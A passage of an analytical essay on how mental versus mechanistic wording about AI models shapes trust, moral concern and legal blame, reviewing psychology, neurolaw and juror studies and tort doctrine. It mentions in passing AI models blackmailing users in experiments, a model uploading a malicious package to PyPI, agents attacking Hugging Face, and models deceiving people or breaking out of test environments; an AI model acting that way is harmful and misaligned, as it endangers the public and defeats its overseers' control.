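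A general introduction to AI seems to have less effect. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 Italian participants a text about the history of AI, a text about its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. Neither AI text detectably raised trust in a set of imaginary AI tools compared with the recipe. The tools' purpose mattered much more, and participants trusted them least in personal relationships. The experiment is weak evidence about vocabulary because it did not compare mental with mechanistic words. Still, it fits Hou and colleagues' finding that the wording of several pages about AI hardly changed readers' judgments of responsibility. The technical text scored 3.2 out of 5 for comprehensibility, a full point lower than the history, so replacing mental words with technical ones may make reports harder to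 understand.

### Description and design

Inie and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphic *description*, the words a writer uses about a system, from anthropomorphic *design*, the human-like features developers give it. Interpretability reports are descriptions. Most evidence that anthropomorphism increases trust comes from studies of design. People in those studies hear a voice or chat with a system, but jurors may never use the system they are judging.

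The best-known of these studies is *The Mind in the Machine*, by Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in which 100 people used a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and presented as female, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

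People attributed more of a mind to Iris than to the nameless self-driving car. They also trusted Iris more on a measure that combined questionnaire answers with physical reactions to a simulated crash (a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, p = 0.02). People with Iris reacted more calmly to the crash on a combined score for heart rate and how startled they looked (0.68 standard deviations, p = 0.001), but the two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.14).

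The crash was virtually unavoidable, and another driver clearly caused it. People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary car, but they blamed Iris less than the nameless one (by 0.44 standard deviations, p = 0.03). Waytz and colleagues had predicted that Iris would receive less blame, because observers normally excuse a competent driver when somebody else causes an accident. So a more humanlike system does not always attract more blame. The researchers could not test what happens when the car is at fault, as it usually is in experiments on AI blame.

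The experiment also can't show whether blame shifted between Iris and its makers, because the blame score averages six ratings of how responsible the car, its designers and the company were and how much punishment they deserved. With about 33 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least roughly 0.7 standard deviations, so the estimates for trust and blame are imprecise. Iris had both a name and a voice, so the experiment can't show the effect of the name alone.

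Later work suggests that hearing a system speak may matter more than the words it uses. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 Americans use an imitation of a language model. It answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Speech made it seem more humanlike and its information seem more accurate. Saying "I" raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk in only one context. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, by Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), compares how four generations of Americans responded to the same features. Speech again had a consistent effect, while "I" had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system less humanlike and trusted it less, whichever version they used.

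Making a chatbot seem more human may not change how much people trust it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries each chatted with one of four versions of an OpenAI model about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, varied its response speed, used emojis and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like was neutral and factual. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the least human-like one, on a five-point scale. They then played a trust game, deciding how much to entrust to the chatbot, with real money at stake. The amounts were almost identical for the two versions (p = 0.97). With nearly 600 people in each of these groups, the result rules out an average effect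 larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in a human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one that had a human-like style but no added warmth. These comparisons were exploratory and covered several outcomes in each country, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

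### Which capacities people trust

People did not trust the human-like chatbot more than the plain one, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this is because they did not see it as more competent or intelligent. If they are right, the phrase "the model knows" could affect trust more than a friendly tone does, because it is a claim about the model's competence.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) provide some support for this idea in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, participants saw what they believed to be ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as knowing and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and enjoyment.

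Participants changed their answer 58% of the time when ChatGPT disagreed with them. Those who rated its intelligence ten points higher on a 100-point scale changed their answer about three percentage points more often. Those who thought it more capable of feeling took its advice somewhat less often. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, no more often than the participants' own first answers, so following it did not make them more accurate.

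Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more often. An experiment that measures only self-reported trust could therefore find an effect that does not extend to behavior.

Colombatto and colleagues did not randomly assign these beliefs, so relying on ChatGPT may lead people to believe it is intelligent, rather than the other way round. The results might also differ for advice about grief or a failing marriage, where people may want an adviser that seems to have feelings. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that trust depends on more than intelligence. In over 2,000 interactions, perceived warmth and cognitive empathy (the ability to understand another's state of mind) predicted both trust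 and anthropomorphism. Perceived competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism, so people can consider a system competent without thinking of it as humanlike.

### Machines, tools and companions

Descriptions can change which mental capacities people attribute to a language model. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 470 US adults who had no specialised knowledge of AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either no video or one of three five-minute videos based on Dennett's three stances. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions with agency and intentions. Participants then rated language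 models on 40 mental capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group of capacities | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each, but people remained sure that language models don't get hungry or tired. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. It also appeared in a second sample of 604 people nine months later.

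The labels in the table are approximate. The "cognitive" group includes knowing, remembering and reasoning, but the "emotional" group includes intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness as well as feelings. People therefore already accept that a language model "knows" things but mostly reject the idea that it "intends" them. If an expert uses both verbs for the same finding, jurors may be surprised only by "intends".

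People who watched the machine video saw no less of a mind in language models than people who watched no video. This suggests that a mechanistic explanation will not remove an impression people already have, though it may avoid adding to it.

People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in language models but trusted their output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). In the second study, Chen and colleagues also measured reliance by giving people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious model. People agreed with the model about 75% of the time whichever video they had watched. The machine video made a difference only when an answer contradicted itself, for example by describing a sunken city as open to divers and then stating that diving there is banned. People who had watched that video agreed with such answers 57% of the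 time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. A mechanistic account may help people notice mistakes, but the three videos differ in content as well as vocabulary, so the benefit may not come from the words.

### Perceived feeling and moral concern

A half-point increase in perceived emotion could affect how people think others should treat a chatbot, even if it doesn't affect whether they use it themselves. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 Americans pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and asked which being it would be more wrong to harm. The beings varied on 11 features, including intelligence and autonomy, and every feature increased moral concern. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from four social capacities: expressing emotions, recognising emotions, cooperating and acting on moral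 judgments.

The researchers described what the beings did, such as "expresses emotions", rather than what they felt, because some people think that machines can't feel anything. Participants still cared more about the beings that expressed emotions. Replacing "the model was desperate" with "the model produced desperate messages" may therefore not remove the effect on moral concern.

Their review of earlier work includes a study by Lee and colleagues that compared mental descriptions more directly. People gave robots more moral consideration when told that the robots could feel, but not when told that they could think and reflect. Gray, Gray and Wegner's two dimensions would predict this pattern. But participants in the experiment by Ladak, Harris and Anthis also gave intelligence some weight, so moral concern doesn't depend on perceived feeling alone.

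Asking people to choose between two beings shows only which one they care about more. Ladak and colleagues instead asked people to rate 26 entities separately. Every AI system scored above a rock and below an ant on moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. Among the AI systems, the robot dog Jennie scored highest. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as the rock.

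The finding that most people think chatbots are conscious reveals very little about how strongly they believe it or whether they would act on it. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports on an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming, who suggested that such beliefs may shape people's moral concern for AI whether or not the systems are conscious. In the 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% of participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having conscious experiences, but the median answer on a scale from 1 to 100 was 6, which is closer to not ruling out consciousness than to believing in it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% of people rated a chatbot as conscious on a five-point scale, yet fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to explain in their own words what made it seem human or not.

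Reports of emotion probably affect these beliefs more than reports of knowledge do. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier study in which emotional expression and self-reflection did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious. The same cue could make the model seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another, so an average effect close to zero could hide strong reactions in both directions.

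Companies also disagree about such words. *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, in Business Standard, reports that Anthropic announced a ban in October 2026 on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. "Cruel" normally implies a victim that can suffer. Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems do not suffer.

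### Moral typecasting

If people believe that an AI system can suffer, they may also blame it less. This idea comes from *moral typecasting*, a hypothesis proposed by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They argue that people tend to see each party to a wrong as either an agent who does it or a patient who suffers it, and find it hard to see anyone as both. Someone who seems able to suffer will therefore seem less blameworthy, and someone who seems responsible will seem less able to suffer.

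This suggests that an expert describing the blackmail experiments on Claude could affect whom a jury blames. Saying that the model "planned" the blackmail attributes agency to it and should make jurors blame it more. They should blame it less if the expert says it was "desperate" when it wrote the threat, because that word attributes experience to it. Anthropic's researchers use "desperate" for the emotion vector that made blackmail more common. The word might also increase blame for the company, since jurors who see the model as a victim may conclude that someone mistreated it.

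If both effects are real, an experiment that combines the two kinds of words could find little change in blame because the effects offset each other. Joo's biographies, for example, gave an algorithm hobbies and likings as well as the ability to make intentional decisions. An expert also couldn't use an average over several kinds of mental words to decide whether to avoid "planned", "desperate" or neither.

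Under the Path Model of blame, "desperate" could also lower blame, but for a different reason. Desperation can excuse an act, as when someone steals food for a starving child, but it can also be a motive, which makes the blackmail look more intentional. To distinguish the two theories, researchers could describe a feeling that neither excuses nor explains the act, such as pain the model felt in an unrelated situation. Typecasting predicts that people would still blame the model less, while the Path Model predicts no change.

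No published experiment appears to have tested whether perceived suffering lowers blame for an AI. The closest study, *The AI Double Standard* (2024), tested the reverse. Participants judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had acted either immorally or neutrally. After an immoral act, they saw the assistant as more of a wrongdoer and as less capable of being wronged. This fits typecasting, but people may instead feel that wrongdoers deserve less protection. The loss of moral patiency was smaller for the chatbot than for the human, perhaps because participants attributed little of it to the chatbot to begin with.

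Some evidence from robots contradicts the typecasting prediction. Ladak and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which people held robots more responsible when they saw more agency or more experience in them. In research that Ladak, Harris and Anthis review, children showed more moral concern for robots they considered more responsible, whereas typecasting would predict less concern. A University of Waterloo news release about Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey similarly links consciousness to planning, intentional action and self-control, which are all needed for moral responsibility.

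Perhaps typecasting applies only to beings that people already accept as part of the moral community. Most people attribute so little mind to an AI system that any sign of feeling could make it seem more like a person, and so more deserving of both blame and sympathy. In that case, "desperate" and "planned" would both raise blame for the model, and a lawyer who tried to win the jury's sympathy by calling the model desperate could lead the jury to blame it more.

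## How judges and jurors respond to scientific descriptions of minds

Nobody appears to have published a test of how judges or jurors respond to testimony about the inside of an AI model. In the closest study, by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors read a paragraph about each AI accident before dividing the fault, but the paragraphs included no interpretability findings. Psychologists have, however, spent two decades testing similar testimony about people. For example, a neuroscientist might give a mechanistic explanation for violence that the prosecutor calls a choice, telling the court that it comes from the defendant's damaged frontal lobe.

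### Thoughts or brain processes

Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, asked students at Georgia State University to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like humans. In one version, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause every decision an Ertan makes. In the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision. In both versions, these causes result from earlier events involving the Ertans' genes and surroundings.

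| Share of students who answered yes | Neural version | Psychological version |
|---|---|---|
| Can Ertans act of their own free will? | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| Do Ertans deserve credit or blame? | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The groups were tiny, but the difference in the second row is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34 to 83 percentage points. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran found the same pattern in 2007 with 1,124 undergraduates, according to Cova and Kitano's (2014) survey of this research, *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*.

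These percentages leave out students who failed a check on whether they had accepted the story's premise. About a third of those who read the neural version failed, and 77% of those who failed thought Ertans deserve credit or blame. Many said that Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes can't account for everything we do. Counting these students would raise the neural figure from 19% to roughly 38%. The gap would still be more than 30 points, but it depends on people believing the neuroscientists.

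Nahmias thinks people hear the neural version as a claim that conscious thought plays no part in what Ertans do, which he calls "bypassing". He thinks most people will hold someone responsible for a decision that had causes, as long as the person's own thoughts were among them. In a later experiment with 249 participants, Nahmias and Murray found that people who denied responsibility were much more likely to believe that the characters' mental states had no effect on their actions. This is a correlation, so some people may have first decided that nobody was responsible and then agreed with whatever supported that view.

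De Brigard and colleagues (2009) gave students a story in which Dennis, out walking with a friend, punches a passing jogger several times, apparently unprovoked. He is later found to have an illness that causes uncontrollable aggression. The two versions of the story differed by one word, calling the illness either "psychological" or "neurological". The average rating of Dennis's responsibility was 3.8 out of 7 in both. With 60 students, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, but the researchers found no difference in their other experiments either.

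Cova and Kitano reply that an uncontrollable illness is a mechanism, whichever adjective describes it. An Ertan's desires and plans are reasons for acting, but Dennis's illness gave him no reason to hit anybody. If they are right, a psychological word affects blame mainly when it gives a reason for the action. "The model planned the blackmail" would then make a model seem more blameworthy, but "the model became fixated on the user's nationality" might not, because a fixation sounds more like a symptom than a reason.

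The Erta experiment may also exaggerate what would happen in court, because it asked participants about the decisions of a whole population, while jurors judge a particular person. Nichols and Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including human choices. Only 14% of participants thought a person there could be morally responsible. But when others read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72% held him fully responsible. With a shorter story about Bill, the figure was 50%.

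### A gene in the sentencing hearing

*The double-edged sword* (Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery, 2012) tested how 181 US state trial judges responded to a biological explanation of psychopathy. The judges read about a man convicted of aggravated battery, in a case adapted from *Mobley v. State*. All read psychiatric testimony that he was a psychopath. Half also read that his psychopathy was related to a low-activity version of the MAOA gene, which affects how the body breaks down several of the brain's signalling chemicals. The researchers also varied whether the defence or the prosecution presented the testimony.

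The genetic explanation reduced the average sentence by about 8%, from 13.93 years to 12.83. It also raised the share of judges listing mitigating factors from 29.7% to 47.8%, according to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2012) reproduces in the blog post *The mis-use of Science*. That share was about 66% when the defence presented the biology (Medical Xpress, 2012). The judges still considered the man morally and legally responsible, as Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It* reports. Experienced judges therefore moved in the same direction as Nahmias's students, but by much less.

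Nahmias replaced a psychological description with a neural one, while Aspinwall and colleagues added a mechanism to a diagnosis that every judge had already heard. An AI expert would often add a mechanism too, first stating that a model deceived its user and then explaining which internal patterns were involved. The sentencing result suggests that this explanation may slightly soften the effect of the claim of deception.

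*Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) reviews legal scholars' objections to the experiment by Aspinwall and colleagues. Aspinwall and colleagues told the judges that treatment does not work for adult psychopaths, which could have made them think more about future danger. The experiment also had no comparison group that heard nothing about psychopathy, so it can't show how much the diagnosis itself added to the sentence.

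German judges responded differently to the same case. The genetic evidence lowered their ratings of the man's legal responsibility but didn't change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the evidence, 23% of the judges ordered him into a secure psychiatric hospital, compared with 6% of those who didn't receive it. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues then gave 317 German law students a manslaughter case. The students considered the defendant less responsible when the testimony included a neurological explanation, but they chose similar sentences and types of custody with or without it. People who consider a defendant less responsible don't necessarily choose a milder outcome, and the options available to a court affect how judges act on that belief.

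Ordinary people show a similar split. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* reports that both brain and psychological evidence of an impulse disorder led lay participants to choose shorter prison terms, and that brain evidence had the stronger effect. Brain evidence also led them to choose longer hospital stays. According to *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives*, a 2022 study, brain evidence may shorten sentences when people think of prison as retribution but lengthen them when they think of it as rehabilitation, because they assume that someone with a biological problem is harder to change.

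A small study with real judges gives less support to the idea that biological evidence has a special effect. Thomaidou and Berryessa (2024), in *Bio-behavioral scientific evidence alters judges' sentencing decision-making*, emailed 880 US judges, and 34 took part. Each sentenced a male first-time offender who had put a delivery driver in hospital after a traffic dispute, under three assumptions about the evidence. The average prison term was 4.2 months with no evidence of a disorder, 1.9 with a brain scan indicating a disorder and 1.8 with a history of trauma. Thomaidou and Berryessa conclude that judges found trauma less mitigating than a brain disorder, but the prison terms don't support this. The judges also considered all three assumptions one after another, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing.

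### Technical detail that explains nothing

A mechanism can also affect jurors by making a weak explanation sound scientific. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested this with explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble imagining someone else's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding and added that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's. Half of the explanations also included irrelevant information about brain scans and circuitry in the frontal lobe.

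*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original experiment, in which all groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience course. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

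Väth and colleagues' own results are mixed. In lectures over more than a decade, they gave one of these items to 887 science students, who rated explanations from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one. In an online experiment with 430 people, adding neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among those with less expertise. The effect did not detectably differ between good and bad explanations, so readers seem to have rated any explanation slightly higher if it mentioned the brain.

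A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants supports a mild effect on laypeople. The effect was larger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they gave jury verdicts. A juror can therefore find an expert's account of a model's activations impressive without changing their mind about the case.

Brain images add little to the persuasiveness of a text. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications, with nearly 2,000 participants, of an experiment in which a brain image had made a text more credible. The image had little or no effect in the replications. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, 2015) reports that irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations seem better, but that adding an image to the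 text made no further difference.

Results from studies of jurors are more mixed. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* describes them as divided, and counts the work of Schweitzer and colleagues, who tested brain images as courtroom evidence, among the findings against a general effect. But Gurley and Marcus found that images of brain damage made students more likely to find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity. The images may have persuaded the students for a good reason, since they are also evidence that the damage exists.

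This research suggests a different risk for interpretability from the one in the Erta experiment. If an expert testifies that "a pattern in the model's activations shows that it knew about the pollution", the mention of activations may make "knew" sound better established than it is, even if the only evidence comes from a probe. Väth and colleagues cite a study in which people also preferred explanations with lower-level detail in other sciences, so the effect probably isn't limited to explanations that mention the brain, though nobody has tested it with activations.

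### "Match" and more cautious conclusions

Forensic scientists face a similar problem with the word "match". Two bullets may have similar marks, but calling them a match suggests that the same gun fired both. In *Mock jurors' evaluation of firearm examiner testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) varied how an examiner stated this conclusion and gave each version to about 200 mock jurors. Jurors convicted more often when the examiner declared a match than when he did not. But verdicts did not detectably change when the traditional wording was replaced with the more cautious versions that judges and government bodies have recommended. Only the weakest statement, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, led to fewer convictions.

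Jurors in that experiment seem to have noticed which side the evidence favoured but largely ignored how firmly the expert stated it. If jurors treat testimony about AI the same way, changing "the model knew" to "the model appears to have represented" may make very little difference. They would be more likely to notice a statement that the interpretability experiment could not determine whether the model used the information, because it leaves that question open.

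Numbers don't remove the problem, since the same number can be more or less convincing depending on how it is worded. Koehler (2001), in *When Are People Persuaded by DNA Match Statistics?*, compared two ways of expressing the chance of a coincidental match. People found the evidence stronger when told that the suspect had a 0.1% probability of matching if he was not the source than when told that one in 1,000 people in Houston would match. The second wording reminds readers that other people in Houston could also match. An expert who reports that removing a pattern changed a model's choice in 30% of cases could likewise add that the choice stayed the same in the other 70%.

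### From a defendant's brain to a company's model

Judges and jurors assume that a criminal defendant has a mind, so a neural description can reduce blame by suggesting that his thoughts did not matter. Many people resist that suggestion, as some of Nahmias's students did. But most people attribute little mind to an AI system, so a mechanistic description can reduce that attribution less, and Chen and colleagues' machine video did not reduce it further. The drop from 77% to 19% on Erta is therefore a poor guide to how much blame an AI company could shift by describing its model in mechanistic words.

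Nahmias's results suggest that people blame a being when they think its own reasons produced its actions, and mental words describe an AI system as having reasons. But his results concern beings that look, talk and behave like us. Hindennach and colleagues found that the wording "The model considers this" made a farming system seem more aware but not detectably more responsible. This is consistent with people needing more than reasons before they blame a machine.

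A mechanism also affects blame differently when somebody built it. Nobody made the low-activity gene in Aspinwall's case, so when judges took a year off the sentence, they did not shift responsibility to anyone else. If a mechanistic report traces an AI system's behaviour to faulty training examples, it identifies something the developer could have prevented. The same kind of explanation that excuses a person may therefore count against a company. This is an inference from the law and the Path Model of blame, and no experiment has tested it with interpretability evidence.

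Two findings bear on how jurors judge companies and their AI systems, though neither is decisive. Research by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors blamed the AI system more often in the two stories where the company that deployed it had helped cause the harm (40% and 37% of responses) than in the two where the company had not (16% and 10%). So evidence against a company does not necessarily clear its AI system of blame, although the stories differed in many other ways.

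People who stop blaming an offender may still want him confined, in a hospital if not in prison. In a roughly similar way, people who don't blame an AI system may still want a court or regulator to take it out of service. A study that measured only blame would miss this reaction. The sentencing experiments are no basis for predicting how large it would be, because withdrawing a product deprives nobody of their liberty.

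### What a trial adds

Everyone in these experiments decided after reading a short text, usually within minutes. In a trial, an opposing lawyer can ask an expert what "knew" means, a judge explains the law and, in jury trials, jurors can argue with one another. There is little evidence that these features weaken the influence of a single word, though defenders of the jury system might reasonably expect them to.

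When Garrett, Scurich and Crozier added cross-examination to the firearms testimony, jurors still treated the cautious wordings much like the traditional ones. The cross-examination was written and the study was online, so a skilled lawyer in a courtroom might do better, though lawyers themselves are not confident of this. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), an interview study, American public defenders complained that judges and jurors accept forensic software uncritically. Some judges had admitted the output of programs that interpret DNA samples because they assumed it was as reliable as traditional DNA evidence. Some of the comments appear under the remark "A machine doesn't have feelings", which suggests that some people trust a machine's evidence because they see no mind in it. Public defenders have a stake in the matter, and they were describing their impressions of past cases.

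Bennett and McLaughlin found that the allure of neuroscience was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without it, perhaps because comparison draws attention to the more scientific-looking version. In a dispute about an AI model, opposing experts might help by showing jurors that the same measurement can be described in two ways, but the expert with more technical detail could also gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

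Legal instructions also don't always stop jurors from blaming an AI system. Before judging any case, the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study learned three legal tests: whether a party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that failure, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Some then applied these tests to the AI system, including one who wrote that "The developer and the AI both showed lack of care". At that stage, their training had not covered the rule that an AI system can't be at fault in law, so these jurors were still following their instructions.

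Later, the researchers explained rules that set fault thresholds, where a small change in fault can greatly change what a party pays, and a calculator displayed the sums. Few jurors moved a party across a threshold. Those who did gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention the rule or the money. Jurors may be unable or unwilling to identify what influenced them, so it is risky to rely on their own later accounts of whether an expert's vocabulary made a difference. The German law students reported no difference in how much the explanation of psychopathy had affected them, although it was associated with their ratings of responsibility.

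None of these instructions warned jurors about wording, so it remains unknown whether a judge's reminder that "knew" is shorthand would help.

Only expertise has reduced such effects fairly consistently. Irrelevant neuroscience did not impress Weisberg's experts, and it impressed Väth and colleagues' more expert participants less. But courts can't turn jurors into specialists, and legal expertise is not enough, since Aspinwall's participants were all judges and were still affected. Petersen and Almor's results for people with more experience of AI were too uncertain to show that familiarity protects against agentive wording.

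The participants in all these experiments judged alone, so the effect of deliberation is untested. A juror who noticed that the expert had never removed the pattern could correct the eleven who missed it. But a confident juror could also repeat "the model knew" until the others stopped asking how anyone had measured it.

Records of real trials don't settle the question either. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe an analysis of hundreds of American criminal cases with biological evidence, whose author rejects the idea that such evidence can hurt the defence as well as help it. Those cases had the real trial conditions that online experiments lack. But lawyers chose when to introduce the evidence, presumably when they expected it to help, so the records can't show what the same jury would have decided after hearing a different description.

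## Mental words in lawsuits, statutes and bills

A plaintiff can't sue an AI system, but a juror who blames the system can still change how much other people pay.

### How blame for a machine could change a verdict

In most American states, jurors in a negligence case assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the plaintiff's percentage reduces the award. Suppose a neighbour of Shill & Co. kept drinking from his well after a warning, fell ill and lost $1 million. A juror thinks the neighbour bears 44% of the fault, the company 36% and the fertiliser model 20%. The verdict form has no line for the model, so the juror has to reassign its 20% to the neighbour, the company or both.

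If the juror regards the model's conduct as the company's own, the company has 56% of the fault and pays $560,000. If she leaves the model out and scales up the other shares in proportion, the neighbour has 55% and the company 45%. In California, the company would then pay $450,000. In the many states where a plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing, it would pay nothing. Mental words could therefore change the outcome of this case if they made the model seem like a separate culprit. Some mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study did rescale the shares this way.

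Other thresholds favour plaintiffs. In Pennsylvania, a plaintiff can usually collect the whole award from a defendant with at least 60% of the fault. The employer in *Spencer v. Johnson* reached 60% only because the court added its employee's share to its own. A court could not do the same with a model's share, because the verdict form would not list one. A juror who wants the company to be liable for the model's part has to include it in the company's share.

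A defendant can also argue that a later event broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act usually breaks the chain. A farmer who leaves a can of petrol by the road has not burned down the barn if a stranger deliberately uses the petrol to do it. "Decided" and "planned" describe that kind of act, so a company whose model is reported to have "decided to hide the pollution" has at least a partial argument that it did not cause the harm.

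The argument is weaker if the company could have foreseen what the model did. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, considers this point in its non-binding *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer or deployer could be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Liability is unlikely when a criminal misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. The Taskforce thus seems to think that a human wrongdoer is more likely than an autonomous machine to break the chain of causation between the company and the harm.

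Punitive damages depend on a human state of mind. In California, a jury can award them for malice, which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or approved the conduct. A model is none of these, so the statement "the model behaved recklessly" can't support punitive damages by itself. Evidence that a director had read about such behaviour and released the model anyway might support them.

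### What the company knew

Mental words in a company's report can also help the plaintiff. American courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a defendant's statements against it. If the developer of the fertiliser model had published a finding that the model "knows which products pollute groundwater and recommends them anyway", the neighbour could use that sentence to show that the developer had *notice*, meaning it had learned of the danger before he fell ill. He would not have to prove that the model knew anything.

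A report's date matters more than its vocabulary in showing that a developer knew of a danger. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's conduct as reckless in September 2026, after the model had uploaded the malicious package to PyPI. That description can't show that the company knew of the danger before the upload, but a plaintiff could cite it after a later, similar incident. A report that a model recommended polluting products in 90% of tests would give the developer notice without any mental words, so a company that removes such words to limit its liability would gain little on this point.

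California's case against OpenAI depends on what the company knew. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. Hundreds of agents allegedly took part over about two and a half days. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

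The complaint also alleges that these models "do not behave predictably", which can be consistent with foreseeability. A dog owner can foresee that the dog will bite someone without being able to predict whom or when. Foreseeability in negligence law usually depends on whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Research showing that models sometimes deceive people or break out of test environments makes such harm easier to foresee, whether or not "deceive" is the right word for what happens inside the model.

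### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which has influenced the criminal law of many states, distinguishes four levels of mens rea, the mental element of a wrong. The table compares what prosecutors must show about a person with what researchers would have to show about a model to justify using the same word.

| Grade | What it means for a person | What a comparable finding about a model would show |
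|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to cause the harm | The model chooses an action because it leads to the harm |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | The model represents the harm as a nearly certain result of its own action |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The model represents such a risk, can take it into account, and goes ahead |
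| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | The model's conduct falls short of a reasonable standard, whatever its activations contain |

Researchers could test for purpose by changing the consequences of an action. Suppose the fertiliser no longer polluted the water but still gave the highest yield. If the model still chose it, pollution was a side effect and not the aim. If the model stopped choosing it, researchers would have good evidence of something like purpose. The rhyming experiments have a similar structure, since changing the ending that the model represented in advance changed the line it wrote.

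A probe that detects "pollution" is far from enough to show knowledge. The model may represent pollution as a topic without representing it as likely, or as something its own choice would cause. Researchers would need to find a representation of the probability of pollution and show, by steering, that it affects the choice. They would also need to show that it was present when the model acted, because criminal law normally requires the mental element to accompany the act.

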